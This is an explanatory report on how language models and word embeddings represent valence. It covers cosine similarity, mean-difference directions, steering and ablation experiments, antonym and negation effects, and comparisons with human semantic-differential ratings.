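# Why language models place good concepts near good ones and bad near bad

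## What does it mean for two concepts to be close together in a language model?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text will continue. The program works on numbers, so it represents every word and every stretch of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called a vector. When researchers copy these vectors out of a model and compare them, they find that concepts people judge good, such as kindness or health, tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The same is true of concepts people judge bad, such as cruelty or disease. Stating this pattern exactly takes a little geometry and some care about which vectors to compare.

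### From text to vectors

Software first splits text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. The model stores a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector called the token's embedding, and in a large model it contains more than a thousand numbers. The embeddings of the tokens in the text pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

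These numbers start out random, and training changes them in small steps so that the model predicts the next token better across a huge body of text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Developers then usually put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant with a chosen character. The distinction matters when explaining where a good–bad pattern comes from, because developers deliberately favour some kinds of answer over others in post-training.

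People use the phrase "embedding space" for three different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. It can mean the input table, where "doubt" has the same vector in every sentence. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied this table in post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. They point out that its rows are weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends, so a pattern among them influences everything the model computes. The phrase can also mean the space of activations, the vectors a model computes at one layer for one position in a text. In "I doubt it" and "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" starts from the same row of the table, but its activations can differ by the later layers. Finally, the phrase can mean the space of outputs from models built to turn a whole sentence or document into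 a single vector, mostly so that a search engine can find texts on the same subject.

### Closeness as an angle

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles, unrelated) to 1 (same direction), and the vectors' lengths don't affect it. Here are four invented vectors of two numbers each, where the first number measures how pleasant the word is and the second combines everything else about it.

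| Word | Invented vector | Cosine similarity with "puppy" |
|---|---|---|
| puppy | (4, 3) | 1 |
| holiday | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| funeral | (−3, 4) | 0 |
| plague | (−4, 3) | −0.28 |

For "puppy" and "holiday", the products add up to 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each vector has length 5 (the square root of 4² + 3²), so the cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. Real models have no number labeled "pleasantness". If they represent pleasantness at all, they spread it over many numbers.

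Whether a cosine is large depends on how many dimensions the space has. A cosine of 0.2 is negligible in two dimensions. In a thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so 0.2 is clearly more than chance would produce. When Kozlowski and colleagues compared the directions for qualities such as kind–cruel and soft–hard in a Gemma model, many of the cosines fell between 0.1 and 0.3, which they regard as substantial.

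Cosine similarity has known weaknesses. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that in some simple linear models it can give arbitrary values, which depend on a technical training setting (regularization) and have little to do with the things compared. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they give reasons for caution there too. Unrelated items can also score high because of anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow range of directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text-embedding model. Developers can also train such models with cosine similarity in mind, and *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a study of automated grading, treats that as a precondition for reading cosine as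 similarity of meaning. A single cosine between two words is therefore weak evidence, and it is much better to compare many words against a baseline of random ones.

### Directions and positions along them

Cosine similarity compares two vectors as wholes. To ask about goodness alone, one needs a valence direction: a direction in the space along which good concepts lie towards one end and bad ones towards the other. (Valence is the psychologists' word for how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, people judge a thing to be.) The simplest recipe is a subtraction. Average the vectors of some good examples, average the vectors of some bad ones, and take the difference:

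v = average(good) − average(bad)

For the invented words, the averages are (3.5, 3.5) and (−3.5, 3.5), and the difference is (7, 0), or (1, 0) once scaled to length 1. The second number cancels because its average is the same for the good and bad words. In a real model, subtraction likewise removes whatever the two sets have in common, so researchers try to match the sets in respects other than valence. If all the good examples were nouns and all the bad ones verbs, the direction would mix valence with grammar. Kozlowski and colleagues use a similar method in which they subtract within pairs of opposites, scale each difference to the same length, and average over ten pairs.

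A vector's projection is its position along the direction. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the vector by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. This gives 4 for "puppy", 3 for "holiday", −3 for "funeral" and −4 for "plague".

Two words can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in valence. Suppose their vectors are (1, 7) and (−1, 7), where the first coordinate is the projection onto the valence direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, the same as for "puppy" and "holiday", even though their projections are 1 and −1. The cosine is high because the words share nearly everything else that the model represents about them.

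Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied the subtraction to activations. They gave GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, short film reviews built on a template, half with adjectives such as "incredible" and half with adjectives such as "horrible", and recorded the activation at the adjective. They also found a direction by four other methods, including k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into two groups without using any information about which adjectives are positive. In the model's first layer, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.03 with any of them. This suggests that the direction does not depend much on the method, though it could still depend on the choice of adjectives, which was the same for all five.

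Projections also show why activations need to be studied separately from the input table. Tigges and colleagues followed words such as "fail" and "doubt" through GPT-2 in sentences that negate them ("You never fail"). These words projected to the negative side in the first couple of layers and to the positive side a few layers later. In 89% of 27 such examples, the projection on the mean-difference direction changed sign between the first layer and the tenth.

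### Testing whether a direction matters

Good words project to one end and bad words to the other, but this is a correlation, and the information in the vectors might not affect what the model writes. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, notes that linear probes (simple classifiers that researchers fit to activations) often pick out features with no causal role in the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes reading a variable out of a model from using it to control behaviour. To test for a causal effect, researchers interfere with the model while it runs.

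Steering means adding the direction to the activations, in some chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αv

Adding 6 × (1, 0) to the invented vector for "funeral", (−3, 4), gives (3, 4), the vector for "holiday". This changes only the vectors in that one run, not the model's weights. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added the sentiment direction in increasingly negative amounts. The continuations became more negative and stayed reasonably coherent. Kozlowski and colleagues instead changed a row of the input table, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful". The model then became more likely to call winter kind as well, although they had not deliberately moved the vector along the kind–cruel direction.

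Ablation takes the direction away. It subtracts from each activation its own projection along v (with v scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Under this operation the invented "puppy" and "plague" both turn into (0, 3), and nothing later in the model could tell them apart. If a task depends on the direction, performance at the task should fall. Tigges and colleagues had a base model from the Pythia family classify one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, and ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy. (A model that scored 90%, where guessing gives 50%, would drop to about 60%.)

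Any damage to a model's activations might hurt its performance, so experimenters also need to remove something irrelevant and compare. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) includes that control. Removing a valence direction from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, lowered its accuracy at judging sentiment by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions of equal size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the paper's three models. This is good evidence that the direction matters for the task, but it doesn't show which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it.

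*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which is about how models represent correct answers, says that steering tests whether a direction has an effect, while erasing it tests whether the model depends on it. Both tests can mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model may carry the same information in several places, so erasing it from one place makes that place look less important than it is. Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, so the sign and consistency of the effect are more reliable than its size.

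### What people mean by good

So far this report has assumed that people sort concepts into good and bad in a regular way, which psychologists established in the 1950s. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) devised a rating form, the semantic differential, on which people place a concept on a seven-step scale between two opposite adjectives, such as kind and cruel. To choose the adjectives, they read 40 nouns to about 200 students and asked for the first descriptive word that came to mind for each. "Good" and "bad" turned up more than twice as often as any other adjective.

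A further 100 students then rated 20 concepts, among them MOTHER, SIN, BOULDER and TORNADO, on 50 scales. The scales overlapped heavily. The students tended to rate the same concepts as kind, beautiful, clean and honest. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlations, yielded three. Evaluation (good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly) accounted for 34% of all the variation in the ratings, potency (strong–weak, large–small) for just under 8%, and activity (fast–slow, active–passive) for about 6%. Later surveys in many other countries found much the same three dimensions.

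Evaluation was the largest factor partly because of how the scales were chosen, as Osgood and colleagues acknowledge. They took the scales from the adjectives that students produced most readily, and nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative. When they drew scales from *Roget's Thesaurus* instead, evaluation's share of the variation that the factors captured fell from 69% to 38%, still more than double potency's share. In the first study, the factors left about half of the total variation unexplained. The factors also change with the subject matter. "High" went with "good" for social concepts, but Navy sonar operators who rated underwater sounds associated "low" with "good". The researchers could distinguish a moral cluster of evaluative scales (clean, fair, sacred) from an aesthetic one (pleasant, sweet, nice), though both correlate in the same direction with the general evaluative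 factor.

Current research mostly uses valence, arousal and dominance, which *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces back to Osgood's three factors. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues, from scores for some 20,000 words, that power, danger and structure fit the ratings better, but valence is still the standard measure for comparing models with people. In 2013, Warriner and colleagues published a widely used list of ratings for nearly 14,000 English words. Raters were asked how happy or unhappy they felt while reading each word, according to the instructions reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). On the published scale of 1 to 9, "happiness" and "vacation" score 8.5 and "rapist" 1.3, according to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024). These ratings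 measure feeling, so a word can score high without naming anything morally good.

People were grouping good concepts with good ones and bad with bad on paper forms long before anyone built a language model. Language models learn from what people write, which suggests that the pattern in their vectors comes from human writing. But developers also shape their models on purpose, so they could have intended the arrangement, and some people suspect that a model that sorts the world into good and bad has purposes of its own, in some sense.

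## Why are the words "good" and "bad" close to each other?

In vectors learned from text, the words "good" and "bad" lie close together, as most pairs of opposites do, even though good concepts tend to lie near other good ones and bad near bad. Aina, Bernardi and Fernández (2018), in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, looked up the nearest neighbours of some adjectives in a set of word vectors. The nearest neighbour of "small" was "large", and the neighbours of "dead" included "alive". Opposites lie close together because of how people use them, and the vectors can still have a direction that separates good things from bad ones.

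### Words that fit the same slots

The main cause is that words people use in similar contexts tend to have related meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym–Synonym Distinction*, credit it to 1950s work by the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth.

Programs that make word vectors turn this regularity into a procedure. One of the best known is word2vec, from 2013. Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015), in *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, set out how its skip-gram version works. The program goes through a large body of text, uses the vector of each word to predict the words around it (up to five on either side, in their set-up), and adjusts the vector so that the prediction improves. Two words with the same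 neighbours have to yield the same predictions, so training moves their vectors together. Language models also learn by predicting words from context, so a similar pressure acts on their input tables. (The mathematics behind this comes later in the report.)

"Good" and "bad" are close because they appear in much the same contexts. People write about good and bad films, weather and news. In "I saw a ___ film last night", the surrounding words don't show which of the two is missing. Opposites are generally alike in nearly every respect but one. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of "giant" and "dwarf", which both name living beings that eat, walk and think, and which differ mainly in height. "Good" and "bad" are both general-purpose judgements, and they differ in whether the judgement is favourable.

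Mohammad and colleagues measured how similar the contexts of opposites are. They took 1,358 pairs of strongly contrasting words from WordNet, a database of English opposites and synonyms. They also paired one word from each pair with a synonym and with an unrelated word about as common as the opposite. For example, they paired "agitation" with its opposite "calmness", its synonym "ferment", and an unrelated word.

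| Kind of pair | Similarity of contexts, average | Standard deviation | Tendency to appear together, average PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.064 | 0.071 | 1.471 |
| Synonyms | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.412 |
| Random pairs | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

On average, the contexts of opposites were slightly more alike than those of synonyms. Pham and colleagues cite this result as showing that the two are "indistinguishable" in average similarity. That slightly overstates the result, because the difference was statistically significant. But scores vary so much within each group that you can barely tell from a single pair's score whether the words are opposites or synonyms.

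### Opposites in the same sentence

A second cause is that people often use a word and its opposite together. The last column of the table shows this using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. A value of 0 means no more often than chance. Opposites had by far the highest average.

Justeson and Katz (1991), in *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives and Their Contexts*, counted how often 35 common pairs of opposite adjectives share a sentence in the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million words of English. "Good" appears in 682 of its 54,717 sentences and "bad" in 125. If the two words occurred independently, about 682 × 125 / 54,717 ≈ 1.6 sentences would contain both. In fact 16 did, about ten times as many, which is about one in eight of the sentences containing "bad". Across all the pairs, opposites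 shared a sentence 8.6 times as often as expected by chance.

Appearing together does not by itself make two words alike. *Good and bad opposites* (Paradis, Willners and Jones, 2009) reports that earlier psychologists doubted co-occurrence could explain why people think of certain words as opposites, since "dentist" and "teeth" often appear together too. But no one would put "teeth" in the place of "dentist". When opposites appear in the same sentence, they also tend to have the same words around them, which strengthens the first cause. In all 16 sentences with "good" and "bad", the two adjectives were either joined directly or placed in matching short phrases, as in "There was good fortune and there was bad". Among all the sentences in which Justeson and Katz found a real contrast between opposites, 63% put them into phrases that were otherwise the same word for word, compared with 7% for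 random pairs of adjectives.

Opposites do not appear in exactly the same contexts. In experiments by the psychologists Walter Charles and George Miller, people who saw sentences with an adjective blanked out seldom confused it with its opposite, so the other words in the sentence must have indicated which one was missing. Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013), in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model*, looked for these clues in German. They built separate vectors from the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occurred within five words of each adjective, and tested whether the cosines could distinguish 97 pairs of synonyms from 97 pairs of opposites. Nouns were the least useful, as one would expect, since a man, a woman or a child can be happy or unhappy. Verbs, such as "cry" and "moan" for unhappy people and "smile" and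 "laugh" for happy ones, were the most useful. In the best setting, vectors made from verbs gave the right answer for 70.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary text therefore contains evidence that distinguishes a word from its opposite, but much of the text around the two words is the same.

### Four words worked through

The previous section gave two vectors with high cosine similarity but opposite valence. Adding two nouns to such a pair shows what happens to a word's nearest neighbours. In these invented vectors, the first number represents what adjectives of judgement share, the second what the two nouns share, and the third valence.

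| Word | Invented vector | Cosine similarity with "good" | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| bad | (3, 0, −1) | 0.8 | −1 |
| puppy | (0, 3, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| plague | (0, 3, −1) | −0.1 | −1 |

Every vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity of two words is their dot product divided by 10. For "good" and "bad" this is (9 + 0 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and for "good" and "puppy" it is 1/10 = 0.1, so the nearest neighbour of "good" is "bad" by a wide margin. The third coordinate still sorts all four words correctly into good and bad, because it doesn't include what the two adjectives share or what the two nouns share.

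The subtraction described earlier recovers this coordinate: the average of "good" and "puppy" minus the average of "bad" and "plague" is (0, 0, 2).

"Good" is slightly closer to "puppy" than to "plague", and "bad" is slightly closer to "plague" than to "puppy". These differences come from valence, but they are small compared with the similarity that comes from being the same kind of word, so a list of the nearest neighbours of "good" is a poor test of valence. Seeing the effect of valence requires comparing words that are otherwise alike, such as a pleasant animal and an unpleasant one, or projecting the words onto the valence direction.

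### Attempts to pull opposites apart

A program that treats opposites such as "hot" and "cold" as near-synonyms will make mistakes in translation or search, so engineers have tried for years to separate them.

Many researchers used a thesaurus to separate synonyms from antonyms. Pham and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia, adding a penalty whenever a word's vector was not closer to its WordNet synonyms than to its WordNet antonyms by a set margin. They then measured how often a pair of synonyms had a higher cosine than a pair of antonyms, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary vectors scored 0.62 and the new ones 0.78. When the researchers left the test words out of the thesaurus data, the score was only 0.66, so most of the gain did not carry over to words without an entry. Nguyen and colleagues used a larger list of synonyms and antonyms and improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on adjectives. Another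 method, counter-fitting, moves vectors together or apart after training, but it also depends on ready-made word lists, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes.

A thesaurus adds outside information, so these results show little about what ordinary vectors already contain. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, tested that more directly. They trained a small neural network, called a contrasting map, to convert existing word vectors into shorter ones in which synonyms lie closer together than antonyms. They trained it on labelled examples, then tested it on words that were not in the training data, for which its only input was the original vector. A classifier told synonyms from antonyms with 65% to 73% accuracy on the original vectors, depending on their source, and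 75% to 88% on the converted ones. The original vectors must therefore already have contained the distinction, in a form that cosine similarity does not reveal. Adding the converted vectors to the originals also raised a simple program's accuracy in classifying book reviews as positive or negative from 69% to 77%.

Such accuracies call for caution because the words in lists of antonyms may differ from those in lists of synonyms, and a classifier could exploit that difference without detecting opposition. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, raises this worry and uses randomly re-paired words as a control in his plots. He compared vectors from word2vec, two other older models and two OpenAI text-embedding models. The cosines of synonyms and antonyms still looked much alike. He then subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and trained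 classifiers on the differences, with no word appearing in both the training and the test data. A small neural network was right about 65% of the time with word2vec and 85% with the larger OpenAI model, which suggests that newer vectors carry more usable information about opposition. A linear classifier, which can only use a single direction, did no better than guessing on any of the models.

This last result is about whether two words are opposites, which is harder to determine than whether one word is good or bad. A single direction can fail at the first task and still succeed at the second, so the result doesn't rule out a valence direction. "Good" and "bad" differ in valence, "tall" and "short" in height, and "hot" and "cold" in temperature, so there is no reason to expect one direction to mark all opposites. Even for a single quality, the difference between the vectors changes sign when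 the two words swap places. In the invented example, "good" minus "bad" and "puppy" minus "plague" both equal (0, 0, 2), while "tall" minus "short" would need its own coordinate.

### "Good" and "not good"

Negation raises the same problem in longer texts. Pham and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that "good" and "not good" get nearly identical vectors in models built on shared contexts. They also tried to learn a matrix that turns an adjective's vector into the vector for its opposite. With ordinary word2vec vectors, the matrix left its input almost unchanged and led to the right antonym for only 2% of new adjectives, compared with 27% with their thesaurus-trained vectors.

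Aina and colleagues measured the effect in a more natural way. They joined every "not" to the adjective after it, so that "not cold" counted as one word, and trained word2vec on 2.7 billion words. They then took the similarity of "not cold" to "hot" and subtracted its similarity to "cold". If "not" reversed the meaning of an adjective, the result would be positive. The average over 198 cases was −0.19, so on average the negated adjective was closer to the adjective itself than to its opposite. Where the opposite has a negative prefix, as in "happy" and "unhappy", the average was −0.04.

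This partly reflects how the language works, because water that is not cold may be lukewarm rather than hot. But the average was just as negative for pairs like "dead" and "alive", which have almost nothing in between. A better explanation is that people say "not dead" and "dead" in the same contexts, when death is already the topic.

Models that turn whole sentences into vectors have the same problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give an example from MPNet, a widely used text-embedding model. "Global warming is real" had a higher cosine similarity with "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

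The same study shows that this can badly affect search. One of its tests uses pairs of queries that differ in a negation, and each query has its own correct document. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but MPNet passed only 8.1%. A model can score below chance by ignoring the negation, because it then ranks the same document first for both queries and gets one of them wrong.

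Truong and colleagues then trained MPNet further on 248,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a hedged version such as "I will probably go to school", and a negated version. The training moved the original towards the hedged sentence and away from the negated one. The share of paired queries the model got right rose to 40.6%, and the cosine between the "real" and "hoax" sentences fell to 0.39. The model also got better at classifying sentiment, but its average score on general retrieval tests dropped from 43.1 to 35.8.

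Models that match captions with images convert both into vectors and compare them by similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the caption vectors for "X" and "not X" over many concepts. Adding "not" changed the vector by 31% of its length, and the changes for different concepts pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The vectors therefore do register negation, and the paper attributes the models' trouble with it to reducing the match to one similarity score. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) likewise argues that a single query vector can weaken an unwanted concept but cannot reject it. For example, someone who searches for a street without cars wants every picture with a car to be marked down, and slightly weakening "car" in the query vector does not do that. Retraining on negated captions has helped, but according to the paper the results remain "far from satisfactory".

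A running language model uses more than one vector per word or sentence. Negation can change its activations from one layer to the next, as it did for "fail" in GPT-2. A later section covers whether the same is true of Claude's representations of emotions.

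## Do word vectors group good things with good and bad with bad?

They do, when the words compared are otherwise alike, such as names of flowers and names of insects. Researchers first showed this in older word vectors, using a test adapted from psychology. More recent work takes hundreds of words and compares their positions in language models' input tables with ratings from a large survey. The positions match the ratings only partly, but the leading dimension in both runs from good to bad.

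### Flowers and insects

In 1998 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues had 32 people pair words as quickly as they could. They were much faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. Psychologists call the procedure the Implicit Association Test and treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate two ideas.

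Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built an equivalent for word vectors, with cosine similarity in place of speed. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two lists of target words, here flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, here pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word w gets a score:

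s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

The subtraction is needed because words with different valences, such as "good" and "bad", can still have a high cosine. In *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, "happy" has a cosine of 0.388 with "positive" and 0.214 with "negative", while "vacation" has 0.085 and 0.062. So "happy" is closer to "negative" than "vacation" is to "positive". But both words are closer to "positive" than to "negative", so subtracting the second cosine from the first (giving 0.174 and 0.023) correctly marks both as pleasant.

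The test then compares the two groups of targets:

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects

This number, the effect size, measures how far apart the groups are relative to the spread of the scores. It can't exceed 2, which it reaches when every flower has one score and every insect another, because the standard deviation is then half the gap between the two scores.

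Caliskan and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers each, which the developers of GloVe, a program similar in purpose to word2vec, had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 using 25 words in each list. Musical instruments were likewise closer to pleasant words than weapons were, with an effect size of 1.53. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that word2vec vectors trained on news articles also gave large effects in every test. Neither set of vectors had gone through post-training, so a model can acquire the pattern without it.

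The gap in scores between the 25 flower names and the 25 insect names could be luck, so Caliskan and colleagues ran a permutation test. The test mixes the 50 words together, divides them into two new groups of 25 regardless of which are flowers, and computes the gap again. The researchers estimated that fewer than one in ten million of the roughly 126 trillion possible divisions would give a larger gap than the real one. A gap this large would therefore be very unlikely if the scores were unrelated to whether a word names a flower or an insect.

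This result doesn't show why flowers are closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones. The pleasant words included "gift", and the unpleasant ones included "poison" and "sickness". People give each other flowers, and they poison insects that spread disease, so part of the gap may come from shared subject matter and only part from a general quality of pleasantness. The permutation test also keeps the pleasant and unpleasant words fixed, so it can't show whether a different choice of pleasant words would have changed the result.

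The result is also relative. Bryson (2017) points out that even "people find flowers more pleasant than insects" is not quite what the original psychological test shows, because one can't take out just part of it. The same effect size could arise if the vectors placed flowers and insects both on the pleasant side, with flowers further along. (ValNorm and VAST, two later tests that another section covers, deal with valence more directly.)

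The effect size of 1.50 in GloVe also can't be compared directly with the 1.35 found in people, because the first is measured against the spread between words and the second against the spread between people. Effect sizes can also be large when there are few words, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns. A test of whether female words are closer to the arts than to mathematics, with eight words per list, gave an effect size of 1.06, but its p-value of 0.018 is far weaker evidence than the flower test gave. A mathematical proof cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) shows that the test systematically overestimates associations. The direction of a result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

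The association test became famous mainly for its results about people. European-American first names were closer to the pleasant words than African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.41, and young people's names were closer than old people's. First names are not good or bad in themselves. The vectors reflect how people write, including their prejudices, so a word's closeness to pleasant words is no evidence that what it names is good.

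### 301 words on 28 scales

An association test reduces two lists to one number, so it doesn't show whether the position of an individual word, such as "sword" or "peace", agrees with what people think of it, or whether goodness is a major or minor way in which words differ. Comparing vectors with surveys can answer both questions. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared publicly available word vectors with surveys on seventeen dimensions of social meaning. The vectors and surveys agreed closely on average, but much better on some dimensions, such as gender, than on others, such as race.

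Kozlowski and colleagues made the most thorough comparison for language models, using the input tables of three post-trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their human data came from an online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, who rated words on scales between opposites such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each person rated only some of the words, and on average 24 people rated each word on each scale.

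The survey in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) reused 360 words and 20 scales from a 1958 study in the tradition of Osgood and colleagues, and added newer scales about society, such as free–unfree. The researchers dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens, because such words have no single row in the table. They also dropped 12 scales that nearly duplicated others, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few pairs of opposites to build a direction. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

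For each scale, they built a direction from ten pairs of opposites. They then computed each word's cosine similarity with each direction and checked whether, for example, the words people rated as kind were also nearest the kind end of the kind–cruel direction. The correlation between the ratings and the cosines ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. This is about half for the best scales and 9% for the worst. Kozlowski and colleagues consider the match strong because the two methods are so different and people's ratings are noisy. That is reasonable for the upper end of the range, but at the lower end one couldn't confidently predict how people would rate a word from its position. Llama 3 models from Meta and Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed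 similar but moderately weaker patterns.

### The scales overlap as they do for people

A model groups good concepts together only if its directions for kind, beautiful and healthy overlap, so that a word that is good in one respect tends to be good in others. If these directions were unrelated, the model could represent each quality accurately without grouping good things together.

People's ratings overlap in this way. For each of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 scales, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated how strongly people's ratings on one scale correlated with their ratings on the other. They did the same with the words' positions in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The overlaps were weaker in the model than in the survey but had much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.82 between the human and model values across the pairs. The correlation was 0.73 when they used every token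 in the model's vocabulary instead of the survey's words.

These figures could still reflect which words are in the vocabulary more than how the model represents the qualities. If most soft things happen to be kind, words' positions on the "soft" and "kind" directions will correlate even if the directions are at right angles. The researchers therefore also measured the angles between the directions. The cosines of these angles had a correlation of 0.76 with the overlaps in people's ratings. So if people tend to rate the same things as kind and beautiful, the model's directions for "kind" and "beautiful" also tend to point the same way.

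Kozlowski and colleagues used principal component analysis, a relative of the factor analysis in Osgood's work, to find out how much of this a few underlying dimensions could explain. The first component is the combination of scales that captures the most variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first three components captured between 40% and 55% of the variation in the Gemma models. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three components would have captured about 11%.

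| Component | People's ratings | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | good–bad and healthy–sick; from "peace" and "graceful" to "thief" and "fraud" | good–bad |
| Second | active–passive and fast–slow; from "army" and "sword" to "soft" and "lazy" | colorful–blank and savory–bland; from "spicy" and "fiery" to "plain" and "slow" |
| Third | from "tornado" and "puppies" to "chair" and "box" | excited–calm and fast–slow; from "rapid" and "danger" to "calm" and "slow" |

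Good–bad contributed more than any other scale to the first component in all three Gemma models. In people, the second component runs from words that suggest strength to words that suggest weakness, which matches potency in Osgood's classic theory. In Gemma, the researchers acknowledge that it is closer to vibrancy, since it separates spicy and colourful things from plain ones. The third component is roughly activity in both people and Gemma. Gemma therefore reproduces the evaluative dimension of human judgement more faithfully than the other two.

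The size of the first component depends partly on which scales are chosen, as it did for Osgood and colleagues. That choice affects the results for people and the model alike, so it doesn't explain why they agree, but it means the 40–55% figure applies to these 28 scales, not to meaning in general.

### Making winter beautiful

The overlap between directions has a consequence that Kozlowski and colleagues could test. Suppose that b is the direction for "beautiful" and k the direction for "kind", each of length 1, and that we move the vector w for "winter" a distance c towards "beautiful". Its projection on the kind direction becomes:

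(w + c b) · k = w · k + c (b · k)

The last term is the distance the word is moved times the cosine similarity of the two directions. The researchers moved each word by 35% of its vector's length. If the cosine similarity of the beautiful and kind directions were 0.3, the projection on the kind direction would change by 0.35 × 0.3, or about a tenth of the vector's length.

Changing a word's vector in the input table might not change the model's answer, because all the model's layers come in between and could cancel out the change or be unaffected by it. To test this, the researchers asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or with "cruel", and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. They averaged the results over ten pairs of opposites, with each pair in both orders. They then moved the vector for "winter", restored it to its original length and asked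 again. They repeated this for each word and each direction.

Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also affected "kind", as mentioned earlier. Across all the pairs of directions, these side effects grew roughly in line with the cosine. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models, but still clear. This is evidence that the overlaps affect what the model writes, at least when someone asks it to judge a single word.

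### What happens when the directions are forced apart

Such side effects are a nuisance for an engineer who wants to change one quality and leave the rest alone. In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed whitening as a remedy. Whitening transforms all the vectors in a table so that they vary equally in every direction and no two of their numbers are correlated:

x′ = Σ^(−1/2) x

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies over the vocabulary and how much each pair varies together. In the simplest case, whitening divides each number by its standard deviation.

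For example, suppose the direction for "kind" is (2, 1) and the direction for "beautiful" is (2, −1), where the first number represents a general goodness they share. Their cosine similarity is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If the vocabulary varies twice as much in the first number as in the second, whitening halves the first number relative to the second. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so moving a word along one would no longer move it along the other.

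Whitening makes steering cleaner, but it lowered the average correlation between Gemma's word positions and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between directions reflects real relations of meaning, because people draw on general goodness when they judge whether something is kind. Removing it from the vectors therefore loses information about those judgements.

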